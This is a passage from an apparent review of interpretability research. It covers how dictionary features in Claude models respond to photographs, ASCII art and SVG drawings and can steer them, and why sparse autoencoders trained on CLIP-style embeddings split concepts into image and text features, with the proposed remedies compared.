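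The team also did not measure sensitivity for images. They explain that sensitivity is hard to measure even for text, because it requires an unbiased set of texts about a concept, and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. An unbiased set of photographs is easier to collect, at least for a famous bridge. Testing the feature on a few hundred photographs taken from different angles, in fog, at night and with the bridge in the background would show how often it fails to respond to the bridge.

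The published steering tests use text. To steer Sonnet, the team split each activation vector into the part that the dictionary reconstructs and the part it misses. At every position in the input, they set one feature to a fixed value in the reconstruction, added the missing part back unchanged and ran the later layers. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Values of a hundred times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over.

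The ranking on the photograph orders features by activation, which was a poor guide to importance on text, so it doesn't show that Sonnet uses the feature to describe the picture. When the team switched off each active feature in turn on two text prompts, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of switching it off was only 0.12. On a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, the feature for California had one of the largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 97th by activation.

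The missing test is to switch off the Golden Gate Bridge feature while Sonnet describes a photograph of the bridge. If Sonnet then described a red suspension bridge without naming it, the feature would be carrying the bridge's identity. If the description stayed the same, the San Francisco and landmark features might be enough for Sonnet to work out the name, or the information might lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not capture. The team already had the tools for this experiment, since they could both run images through the dictionary and set features to zero.

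### Naming a feature by its strongest examples

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is named after the text that activates it most strongly. Most tokens that activate it do so only weakly, and on one reading of the published score plots, the typical active token has nothing to do with the bridge. If that reading is right, the label fits the rare tokens that activate the feature strongly but doesn't describe most of what activates it.

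The objection matters if later layers also use the weak activations. If a feature has an activation of 60 on 50 tokens and 5 on another 950, the strong activations add up to 3,000 and the weak ones to 4,750. An explanation based only on the 50 strongest examples would miss more than half of the feature's total activity. If the weak activations also helped the model with some unrelated task, switching the feature off to stop the model talking about the bridge would make it worse at that task too.

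Templeton's team expected the weak activations and considered several causes. A feature's strength might reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example of the concept is. The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, and features whose directions are not exactly at right angles may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong. They argue that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones probably mean little. As evidence, they report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing reconstruction error.

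This answers part of the objection, because the weak activations can't carry much of the information if the reconstruction is almost as accurate without them. But a small reconstruction error can still have a large effect on the output. Removing only the weak activations and measuring how much worse Sonnet becomes at predicting text would settle the matter.

The objection is harder to answer for images, because the team had only a hand-picked collection of photographs, which can't show how often the feature fires weakly on unrelated pictures. For text, the team had examples drawn from equal-width bands across the whole range of activation, much as Goh and colleagues did with images for the Trump neuron. Such bands show what a feature responds to at each level, but they make strong activations look far more common than they are. Nobody has published an analysis of Sonnet's responses to images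 across the whole range, so the weaker responses may differ from the strongest ones, as they did for CLIP's East Africa neuron.

### Faces and animals drawn in characters and code

A model can also receive a picture as text. ASCII art is a drawing made of typed characters, for example slashes for the outline of a head and two @ signs for eyes. SVG is a file format that stores a drawing as code, listing the position, size and colour of each circle, curve or other shape. A web browser turns the code into a picture, but a language model given the file as text receives only the code.

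Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025, *Circuits Updates*), of Anthropic, studied how Claude models represent drawings written as code. They call the features they found "cross-modal", and count prose, ASCII art and SVG as different text-based modalities. All the input consists of text tokens, so the features show that a model can link different forms of depiction, but not that it can link text with images. The link is still far from trivial, because the code for a circle that depicts an eye looks nothing like the word "eye".

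The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in ASCII and SVG and removed every comment or description that might identify the face or its parts. They then examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's features using a dictionary trained on a middle layer. One feature fired on the eyes in the ASCII face, on the circles for the eyes in the SVG face and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. They found similar features for other parts, such as mouths and ears, and for whole animals, such as cats and dogs, in models ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

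The eyes feature depends on what comes before the eyes. An @ sign on its own doesn't activate it. For the ASCII face, the top two lines of the head (a single underscore, a forehead made of slashes and then the two @ signs) were enough. For the SVG face, the feature needed only the circle for the head before the smaller circles. Details such as the number of characters in each line, the colour of the circles and the width and height of the drawing also affected it.

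When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the rest of the face, the activation vanished, even though the drawing now included the whole face in yellow. The model's activations at any point in the file can depend only on the text up to that point. A small black circle on the first line could be an eye, a wheel or a full stop, and later lines can't change the activations there. The feature therefore responds to what a shape represents in the drawing so far, and the circle's code alone isn't enough to activate it.

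### Rearranging a dog

The team then studied a more complex SVG drawing of a dog, using the base version of Sonnet 4.5, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They found features for many parts of the body, and the eye, mouth and nose features were the same ones that responded to the ASCII face. Several features overlapped on the same lines of code, but each was strongest on the code for its own body part.

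Four lines of the code define the dog's eyes. When the researchers moved one of the circles above the ellipse for the dog's body, the feature's response to that circle fell. The feature still responded to the other eye, the pupils, the ears and the nose. Once the drawing has begun to look like an animal, the model seems to treat any suitable shape as a possible eye. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds.

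A feature for mouths and lips showed a similar effect. In the original drawing, it fired most on one of the two curves that form the dog's muzzle. It also fired briefly at the start of the curve for the tail, but stopped as soon as the code gave the curve's coordinates. When the researchers moved all the curves away from the eyes, the feature fired most on the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners, and kept firing through to the bell. They could not tell whether the collar's colour and shape or its position in the code and the drawing caused this.

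The rearrangements help test whether the model has only memorised familiar drawings. Yellow smiley faces with two black dots are common on the web, and the feature's dependence on colour and size suggests that familiarity does help. Training files also often contain labels, such as a comment that reads "eyes" above two circles, and a model could learn the link from them, much as CLIP probably learned to read from labelled products. However, memorisation would not explain why the response moves from the muzzle to the collar when the curves move. The team also tested a dog drawn by a person and found similar features for its eyes, mouth, legs and head. The nose came before the eyes in that file, and no feature for noses responded until the team moved the nose below the eyes.

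The researchers also looked at a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a subject that the programmer Simon Willison made popular as a test of a model's artistic ability. Features for bicycles, wheels, feet, tails, eyes and mouths fired on the matching parts, and a feature for soft, fluffy textures fired on the wings. A feature for birds responded only very weakly. The model seems to have recognised the parts more easily than the whole, but one drawing is not enough to support a general conclusion.

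These tests use individual drawings, so they don't measure how often the features respond this way. The eyes feature fires on ears and the mouth feature fires on a collar, so the features may not be very selective within a drawing. A useful control would be a drawing of a car with two round headlights in the same position as the eyes. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like early experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper.

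### Turning a smile into a frown

To test whether features also shape what a model draws, Tarng and colleagues gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The code contained a yellow circle, two black circles and a curve for the mouth, with no labels. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face, with the mouth slightly lower.

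The mouth in the prompt runs from the point (30, 60) to the point (70, 60), and a control point at (50, 80) pulls it to one side. SVG measures height downwards from the top of the picture, so the control point lies below the two ends. If its height is $y_c$, the middle of the curve is at the height

$$\frac{60 + 2y_c + 60}{4} = 30 + \frac{y_c}{2}$$

With $y_c=80$, the middle of the mouth is at 70, lower than the ends, which makes a smile. At $y_c=60$ the mouth is straight, and at $y_c=40$ it is a frown. A model can therefore change the expression by changing one number, but it must change it in the right direction.

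The researchers chose features that fired on plain sentences about a concept, such as "smile" or "cat", and then steered the drawing with them. Negative steering with a smile feature produced a frown, or a straight mouth at an intermediate strength. The same feature also turned the smile in an ASCII face into a frown. Positive steering with a cat feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a wrinkle feature added wrinkles. The new elements kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

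This is causal evidence across forms of depiction, which the 2024 paper doesn't offer for photographs. The researchers found the features in prose, and adjusting them changed the numbers and shapes in a drawing that contained no words about smiles or cats. The cat is a better example than the frown, because the frown required a negative feature value, which never occurs in ordinary use. Setting the smile feature to zero while the model copied the face would show whether the feature is necessary for drawing a smile.

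The features used here differ from those that recognise eyes. The team calls them "motor neurons" because they mainly make the model more likely to say a certain word. For example, the smile feature tends to fire just before the word "smile", and it also fired on the ASCII face shortly before the mouth. The researchers report that such features worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input. As a result, the evidence that Claude recognises parts of a drawing and the evidence that features control drawing come largely from different kinds of feature.

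GPT-J's horse neurons may only help to produce a word, and the same objection applies less strongly to the motor features. A feature that only raised the probability of the word "cat" would add the word to the file, perhaps as a label, but would not draw whiskers. Later layers must therefore use the feature as information about what to draw. How they turn it into coordinates is unknown, and the researchers leave open whether the model forms anything like an inner picture before it draws.

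### Image input in Anthropic's 2026 work

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes an example of image recognition among experiments that otherwise use text. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding out which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. It measures how a small change in the activation vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. The effects are then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

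$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects that occur in only one context, so a high score means the model is generally disposed to output the word, either next or later in the text.

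The introduction to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives six examples from Sonnet 4.5 in which the model's assessment appears nowhere in the text. One is the recognition of an image of a face, but the introduction doesn't specify whether the face was a photograph or a drawing made of characters. A drawing is quite possible, since Tarng's team had studied ASCII faces in the same model nine months earlier.

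Even with a photograph, the example would test something different from the Golden Gate Bridge example. Each direction that the lens finds belongs to one word by construction, as with the word lists for GPT-J's neurons. A high score for "face" would show that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the picture in a form it could put into words, but not that the same dictionary feature fires on both pictures of faces and sentences about them.

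The paper's interventions could nevertheless provide the causal test that is missing for photographs. In one, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about a country. Its answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. Researchers could try the same with a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, replacing the bridge's direction with one for another bridge or city. If Sonnet then gave the wrong location and opening year, that would show that the photograph and the typed name lead to the same internal representation, and that the model uses it.

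## Dictionaries trained on CLIP embeddings: one concept, two features

Most features in a dictionary trained on CLIP embeddings respond almost only to pictures or almost only to captions. For example, a photograph of a baseball game and a sentence about baseball activate different features. Researchers call this the modality split. It is surprising because CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and the dictionary can learn from both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, responded to both the bridge's name and a photograph of it, although the dictionary containing it was trained only on text.

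### Features that prefer one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are later models that, like CLIP, have separate encoders for images and text, while AIMv2 learns by predicting its input piece by piece. The researchers ran the COCO photographs and captions through each model and trained dictionaries on 600,000 of the resulting embeddings.

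They first compared several kinds of dictionary and chose BatchTopK, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the others with the same number of active features. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising total activation. Their dictionaries had 4,096 features.

For each feature $i$, they computed a modality score,

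$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all inputs of that kind. A feature that is active only on images scores 1, one that is active only on text scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, the most common scores were at the two extremes, and Papadimitriou and colleagues describe almost all the features as single-modality. The pattern was even stronger when they weighted each feature by its energy, which is its average activation. The features that do most of the work of reconstruction therefore belong to one modality.

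A dictionary can also differ from one training run to the next, so the team trained five on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random starting points. For any two dictionaries, they matched up the features as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. The average was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 among the 512 that accounted for about 99% of the energy. Common features, such as "red" or "two women", reappear in every run, while rare ones, such as "yaks", often don't. Changing the training data from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many features of each kind the dictionary learned, but left the high-energy features much the same. So neither the random start nor the mix of data explains the split.

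Many single-modality features have directions almost at right angles to those that distinguish pictures from captions, and they work poorly as classifiers of modality, even though each fires for only one of the two. One possible explanation is that a small tilt toward a modality direction is enough to stop a feature from firing on the other modality. Suppose every picture has a component of 0.6 along some modality direction, every caption has −0.6, and a baseball feature has a cosine of 0.2 with that direction (an angle of about 78°). The modality then adds 0.12 to the feature's activation on pictures and subtracts 0.12 on captions. If baseball itself contributes 0.2, the activation is 0.32 on a picture and 0.08 on a caption, so a cut-off at 0.1 removes the caption's activation entirely.

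If features mostly belong to one modality, CLIP's ability to match pictures with captions must rely on pairs of features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score. For an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

averaged over matching image–caption pairs. The score is high if the two features tend to be active on the two halves of the same pair and also point in similar directions. The similarity of a reconstructed image and caption is the sum of $z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$ over all pairs of features. Adding up the whole table of bridge scores therefore gives the average similarity of matching pairs, apart from what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Each entry shows how much one pair of features contributes.

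Two features can get a high score without meaning the same thing. For example, surfboards in pictures and the word "wave" in captions often occur together, so their features would score high if their directions were similar.

### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings occupy separate, roughly cone-shaped regions of the shared space, even in models trained to align them. This separation, called the modality gap, differs from the modality split, which concerns the features of a dictionary rather than whole embeddings.

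CLIP's loss function does little to discourage the gap. Suppose that every image embedding contains the same extra vector $a$, every caption embedding contains $-a$, and everything else they contain is at right angles to $a$. If $\gamma_i$ is the rest of image $i$ and $\gamma'_j$ the rest of caption $j$, their similarity is

$$s_{ij}=(\gamma_i+a)\cdot(\gamma'_j-a)=\gamma_i\cdot\gamma'_j-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

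The gap lowers every similarity in the batch by the same amount. The loss depends on the ratio of $e^{t s_{ij}}$ to the sum of such terms in the same row or column, so the factor $e^{-t\lVert a\rVert^2}$ cancels. Because embeddings have a fixed length, a large $a$ makes the content component shorter and shrinks the differences between similarities, but the scale factor $t$ can grow to compensate.

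This explains why a gap can persist, but not how it arises. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reviews causes proposed in earlier work, including the narrow cone in which an encoder's outputs tend to lie, the dynamics of contrastive training and badly matched training pairs. The paper also proves a more general version of the calculation above. If information specific to images is at right angles to information specific to text, removing both leaves the ranking of matches unchanged.

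Even with a modality gap, a dictionary could have one feature for "this is an image", one for "this is text" and a shared feature for each concept. Ordinary training doesn't find such a dictionary, possibly because nothing in the training favors it or because CLIP itself doesn't store concepts that way.

### A better-aligned dictionary exists

In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue that much of the problem comes from how dictionaries learn. They call a dictionary split if none of its features ever activates for both images and text. The definition is idealised, since real dictionaries have some shared features.

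Their theorem starts with $n$ pairs of embeddings and makes two assumptions. The embeddings in each pair have a similarity above some positive constant, and a split dictionary with $p$ features reconstructs every embedding exactly from at most $K$ of them, with no negative activations. The theorem states that there is then another dictionary, with $p+n$ features, that reconstructs every embedding exactly from at most $K+1$ features and gives the two members of every pair overlapping codes. (An input's code is the list of its feature activations.)

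The proof builds the new dictionary one pair at a time. Since an image and its caption have similar embeddings, at least one active image feature must point partly in the same direction as an active text feature. Call these directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, and suppose that the cosine between them is 0.58. The text direction can then be split into a part along the image direction and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

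$$w_2=0.58\,w_1+0.81\,r$$

Adding $r$ to the dictionary lets the caption's code combine the image feature $w_1$ at strength 0.58 with $r$ at 0.81. The image's code still has $w_1$ at full strength. Reconstruction remains perfect and the two codes now overlap, but the caption's code has one more active feature.

The theorem guarantees only that the overlap is greater than zero, which could be tiny. It allows one new feature for every pair, so a million pairs could require a million new features, although in practice one remainder per concept might be enough. It shows that the new dictionary is possible, but doesn't show whether it describes CLIP better than the old one. It does establish that a split dictionary isn't the only way to reconstruct the embeddings accurately, and that the standard training objective has no term that favours overlap.

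To supply one, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse loss. For an image code $z$ and a caption code $w$, the added term is

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If the image activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1, the sum is $1+1=2$. If both activate the same feature, it is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, so sharing a feature gives a smaller penalty. Training also uses cross-modal masking, which disables the same random fifth of the features (a tenth for audio) for both members of a pair at each step, so both can activate only the remaining features. This also gives rarely used features a chance to learn.

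The table shows how many features were active on at least one of 10,000 validation images, on at least one of the 10,000 matching captions, on both, or on neither. The CLIP dictionaries were trained on COCO, and the other two pairs on CC3M, a large set of captioned web images.

| Model | Training | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
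| CLIP | Group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2 | Standard | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2 | Group-sparse with masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2 | Standard | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2 | Group-sparse with masking | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

The standard CLIP dictionary has more features in the "both" column than in the two single-modality columns together, which seems to contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues. The difference comes largely from the measure. The "both" column counts any feature that is active at least once in each modality, so it includes a feature active on 3,000 images and one caption, even though that feature's modality score is very close to 1. Requiring a feature to be about equally active in both modalities is a much stricter test, so a reported share of multimodal features means little unless the test is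 stated.

The method's effect also varied by model. In CLIP, the number of image-only features fell by more than two-thirds. In SigLIP2, the single-modality features hardly changed, but the dictionary gained many features that respond to both modalities, mostly from features that had been inactive.

To test whether the shared features are useful, Kaushik and colleagues also tried zero-shot classification with codes in place of embeddings. This can't work with a completely split dictionary, because image and text codes never overlap. For a CLIP model with 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet, codes from a standard dictionary gave 30.3% and codes from the new one gave 37.3%, so even the improved codes lose much of what CLIP uses to classify ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP itself. For SigLIP2, accuracy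 rose only from 45.1% to 48.1% on ImageNet and fell slightly on CIFAR-10.

The training scheme also subtracts a separate learned offset from each modality before encoding, whereas the standard dictionary, as the team defines it, uses one offset for both. Separate offsets can remove the constant part of the modality gap. The team tested the group-sparse loss with and without masking but didn't test the offsets alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from them.

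A split dictionary can also mislead someone who uses it to explain a classifier. The team trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs. They named each dictionary feature after the word or phrase with the most similar CLIP text embedding, then listed the features that contributed most to the "blonde" decision. The standard dictionary's list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The new dictionary's list included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which pointed to a known bias in the data, where blonde hair is linked to women. The strange names don't necessarily mean that the classifier responds to cacti, because naming an image feature by its nearest text only works well if image and text directions agree.

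They also tested CLAP, a model that matches audio with text. When they raised a "violin" feature in the code for the query "A peaceful song", the top search result changed from a recording without a violin to one with a violin in the background, and at a higher setting to one with a violin as the main instrument. In this single example, a feature named from text changed which music the system retrieved.

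### The same concept in two directions

The group-sparse loss assumes that it makes sense to put a concept's image form and text form on one feature. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, question this. They write the embeddings of an image and its caption as

$$x=\Phi z=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\Psi z=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ is its direction in image embeddings and $\psi_i$ its direction in text embeddings, all of length one. Earlier methods assumed that $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the same. If they differ, a dictionary that learns two features for the concept is describing the embeddings correctly.

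Nobody can observe these directions, so the team estimated them using the directions of dictionary features. For each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they trained one dictionary on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 features. To find matching features, they correlated each image feature's activation with each text feature's activation over image-caption pairs from COCO. They then computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the directions of each matched pair.

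Pairs with higher correlations tended to have smaller cosine distances, but the distances didn't cluster near zero, even for pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more. CLIP's image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. The distance for "policeman" was 0.50. Results were similar for the larger versions of the four models.

A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55°. In a space with 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is usually within 0.1 of zero, so CLIP has clearly brought the two directions for baseball much closer together than chance, without making them equal.

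Part of the 0.42 distance could come from the method. Two dictionaries trained on the same images would also produce slightly different directions, and the team doesn't report how far apart those would be. As a rough guide, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a cosine of 0.92 between runs for frequent features, which is a distance of only 0.08. But the average cosine for all features was 0.16, so for rare features the difference between runs could be as large as the difference between text and images. The matched features may also differ in meaning. A feature for pictures of baseball may respond to grass and uniforms, and a feature for sentences about baseball may respond to team names.

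The team then works out which dictionary has the smallest reconstruction error. They assume that concepts occur independently and so rarely that two almost never appear together. In this limit, the error depends only on how well the dictionary can reconstruct each direction by itself. Each of the $n$ concepts has one direction for images and one for text, so there are $2n$ directions. A dictionary with at least $2n$ features can give each direction its own feature and reduce the error to almost nothing. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours splitting each concept into an image feature and a text feature whenever the dictionary is large enough.

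Suppose instead that the dictionary has to represent both baseball directions with one feature. The best choice is the direction halfway between them. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two originals, the halfway direction captures $(1+\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each and loses

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}=\frac{1-0.58}{2}=0.21$$

So each direction loses 21% of its squared length, whereas with two features the loss would be zero.

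A smaller dictionary doesn't reliably fix the split. With too few features, it has to merge some directions, and the error is smallest when it merges those that are close together, whatever they mean. If the image directions for baseball and softball had a cosine of 0.7, merging them would lose only 15% of each. Merging the two sports would then add less error than merging baseball pictures with baseball sentences.

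Lee and colleagues also calculate the group-sparse loss for a single concept that always has strength 1 and whose directions have a cosine of 0.58. Two separate features give a loss of $2\lambda$, all of it from the penalty. One shared feature gives 0.42 in reconstruction error plus a penalty of about $1.26\lambda$. The shared feature has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.57. Above about 1.26, leaving the concept out of the dictionary gives the lowest loss. The penalty can make the dictionary share a feature, but the shared feature has the same 21% reconstruction error at any $\lambda$.

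The team suggests that the directions might differ because common concepts get more pressure to align than rare ones. CLIP's training raises the similarity of matching pairs, and under the team's assumptions each concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs. The team presents this as one possible source of the difference and doesn't test it, though one could check whether the distances are larger for rare concepts.

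They also claim that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. In their proof, a gap means only that matching embeddings aren't always identical. They assume that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, but real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The caption of a baseball photograph, for example, rarely mentions the sky or how the photo is cropped, so the two embeddings would differ even if every shared concept had the same direction in both.

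### Shared features and features for one modality

Dhimoïla's team centres its explanation on this difference in content. They distinguish the inputs that activate a feature from the information it carries. A feature may fire only on images and still carry information that helps match them with captions, as the single-modality features in Papadimitriou's dictionaries seem to. Other features carry information specific to one modality, such as signs of bad cropping in a photograph.

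Cross-modal redundancy is the idea that a concept expressed in both images and text should leave matching traces in both. Under the Iso-Energy assumption, a feature that represents a shared concept should have the same average squared activation for images as for text. To encourage this, the training loss includes a small term that rewards matching image-text pairs for having similar codes. The dictionaries use matching pursuit, which chooses the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution from the embedding and repeats the process on what is left.

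The first test used artificial data with known correct features. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, a standard dictionary recovered the pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.29, and the aligned one reached 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. The extra term didn't harm recovery when its assumption was false, but 0.52 is modest for the case the method is designed for.

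The standard dictionary's failure on identical directions shows that a dictionary can go wrong even when the model has stored each concept in one direction. But Lee's team found that when the directions were identical in their artificial data, a single dictionary for both modalities had lower errors than two separate dictionaries. The two teams used different kinds of dictionary and different artificial data. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that matching pursuit may tend to learn duplicates of a feature, which might explain why their standard dictionary did badly.

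They then trained both versions on a million embeddings from each of six models, including two sizes of CLIP and two of OpenCLIP. Reconstruction hardly changed, with explained variance falling by about two percentage points in the smaller CLIP model and by about one point or less in the others. To measure which features match images with captions, they divided the contribution of features active in both modalities by that of features active in only one. In the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23. The team writes that it rose more than tenfold across models, but in the other five it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The smaller CLIP model's starting value was also unusually low. TopK, a simpler kind of dictionary, reached 1.98 on the same model without any alignment term.

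In the aligned dictionaries, most features were moderately active in both modalities, and a few very strong ones were active in only one. These single-modality features behaved largely like fixed offsets for "image" and "text". When the researchers removed them, the image and text embeddings overlapped almost completely. Earlier methods, which shifted the averages of the two groups together, had left them visibly separate.

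They report that closing the gap this way doesn't harm performance. This is roughly right for five of the six models, where their measure of lost retrieval accuracy was 0.021 or less. It was 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model, so some of the features the method classed as single-modality were still helping CLIP match pictures with captions.

Removing these features also made it easier to edit an embedding with text. For example, someone with a picture of a ruby could search for a sapphire by adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the picture's embedding. But the text embedding also adds features specific to text, so the result resembles neither a real image nor a real caption. Adding only the features shared by both modalities brought the edited embeddings closer to those of real images. A score measuring how much they differ from real image embeddings fell from 0.97 to 0.77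 for CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2. Retrieval on a fashion benchmark didn't get worse.

### How the remedies compare

As a remedy, Lee's team trains separate dictionaries for images and text, measures which features are active on the same image-text pairs, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text features so that matching features have the same number. This doesn't change the directions in either dictionary, so reconstruction is exactly as good as before.

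They compared this with a single dictionary for both modalities, with and without the two alignment losses. All the methods had the same total number of parameters and were trained on about 2.8 million image-caption pairs from CC3M. The table shows two of the models. Reconstruction error is measured on COCO embeddings, and retrieval is the percentage of photographs for which a correct caption ranked first when only the codes were used.

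| Dictionary | CLIP ViT-B/32: error | Retrieval (%) | ImageNet (%) | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14: error | Retrieval (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, standard | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 0.133 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Single, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 0.134 | 27.1 | 50.3 |
| Single, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 0.162 | 23.7 | 53.9 |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
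| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 | 0.129 | 27.4 | 42.4 |

The separate dictionaries score almost zero before matching because their features are numbered arbitrarily, so image feature 12 is unrelated to text feature 12. After matching, retrieval in CLIP is more than twice as good as with any single dictionary. The group-sparse loss raises reconstruction error by about 17% in CLIP and 22% in OpenCLIP, an increase that Lee's calculation predicts, but the loss also gives the best ImageNet accuracy in both models.

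In the larger OpenCLIP model, the advantage of matching almost disappears for retrieval, where it scores 27.4% against 27.1% for the Iso-Energy loss, a difference well within random variation. On ImageNet, matched dictionaries do worse than the ordinary single dictionary. Results also depend on how many features may be active at once. When the limit in the smaller CLIP model is 64 instead of 32, the group-sparse loss scores slightly higher than matching on the same retrieval test (11.8% against 11.2%) and much higher on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%). Matching does preserve reconstruction, as Lee and colleagues claim, but no single method is best at every task.

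The ImageNet results may be weaker because the matching method has to pair features one to one. It gives an image feature a partner even if the feature has no real counterpart in text, and it can't match a text feature such as "dog" to several image features for different breeds. Learning shared features during training might handle these cases better, but the comparison can't show whether it does.

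The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other two methods either. Dhimoïla's team developed their loss for matching pursuit dictionaries, but Lee's team tested it with TopK and BatchTopK. Lee's team mentions the group-sparse method's loss but not the masking that Kaushik's team combined with it. In Kaushik's experiments, masking accounted for some of the ImageNet gain, raising accuracy from 35.4% to 37.3%.

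Lee's team also tested steering. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature that best distinguished captions mentioning the object from other captions. They then added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object, and looked for the most similar photographs in the test set. Their method retrieved photographs containing the object more reliably than the alternatives. This is good evidence that the matched features represent the same objects, because the researchers chose each feature by its response to text and tested it on images. However, the test only measured how the embedding moves, not how a system that uses CLIP would behave.

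### Whether the explanations contradict each other

Kaushik proves that a dictionary with overlapping codes can reconstruct the embeddings perfectly. Lee calculates that representing two different directions with a single feature loses information. These results are compatible because the dictionary in Kaushik's theorem avoids the loss by representing the caption with more than one feature. In the baseball example, the caption uses the image feature at 0.58 and the remainder at 0.81.

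This third option has the same number of features as Lee's two separate ones. It doesn't appear in Lee's calculation because their theory allows only one active feature at a time. If two were allowed, the group-sparse penalty for the overlapping version would be

$$\sqrt{1^2+0.58^2}+0.81\approx1.97$$

which is slightly less than the 2 for separate features. Even a small penalty would then favour overlap, with no loss in reconstruction. The cost would be in sparsity, since the caption needs two active features instead of one. A dictionary that may use only 32 features per input would have to give up something else to make room. That suggests a fuller explanation of the split. Different directions make separate features the most economical description, and the limit on active features rewards economy.

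Even so, Kaushik's team treats the split mainly as a fault in how dictionaries learn, while Lee's team treats it as a correct description of how CLIP arranges concepts. The disagreement between Lee's and Dhimoïla's accounts is sharper, because Lee's places the difference in each concept's direction and Dhimoïla's places it in separate features for images and text. These can be two descriptions of the same embeddings. Suppose that each image direction consists of a shared part $s_i$ and a common image component $a$, and that each text direction has the opposite component:

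$$\phi_i=0.89\,s_i+0.46\,a,\qquad \psi_i=0.89\,s_i-0.46\,a$$

If $a$ is at right angles to every $s_i$, the cosine between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ is $0.79-0.21=0.58$, as for baseball. One could describe these embeddings with two directions per concept, or with one shared direction per concept plus one feature for images and one for text. In the second description, the 21% lost by merging the two baseball features is information about modality, not baseball.

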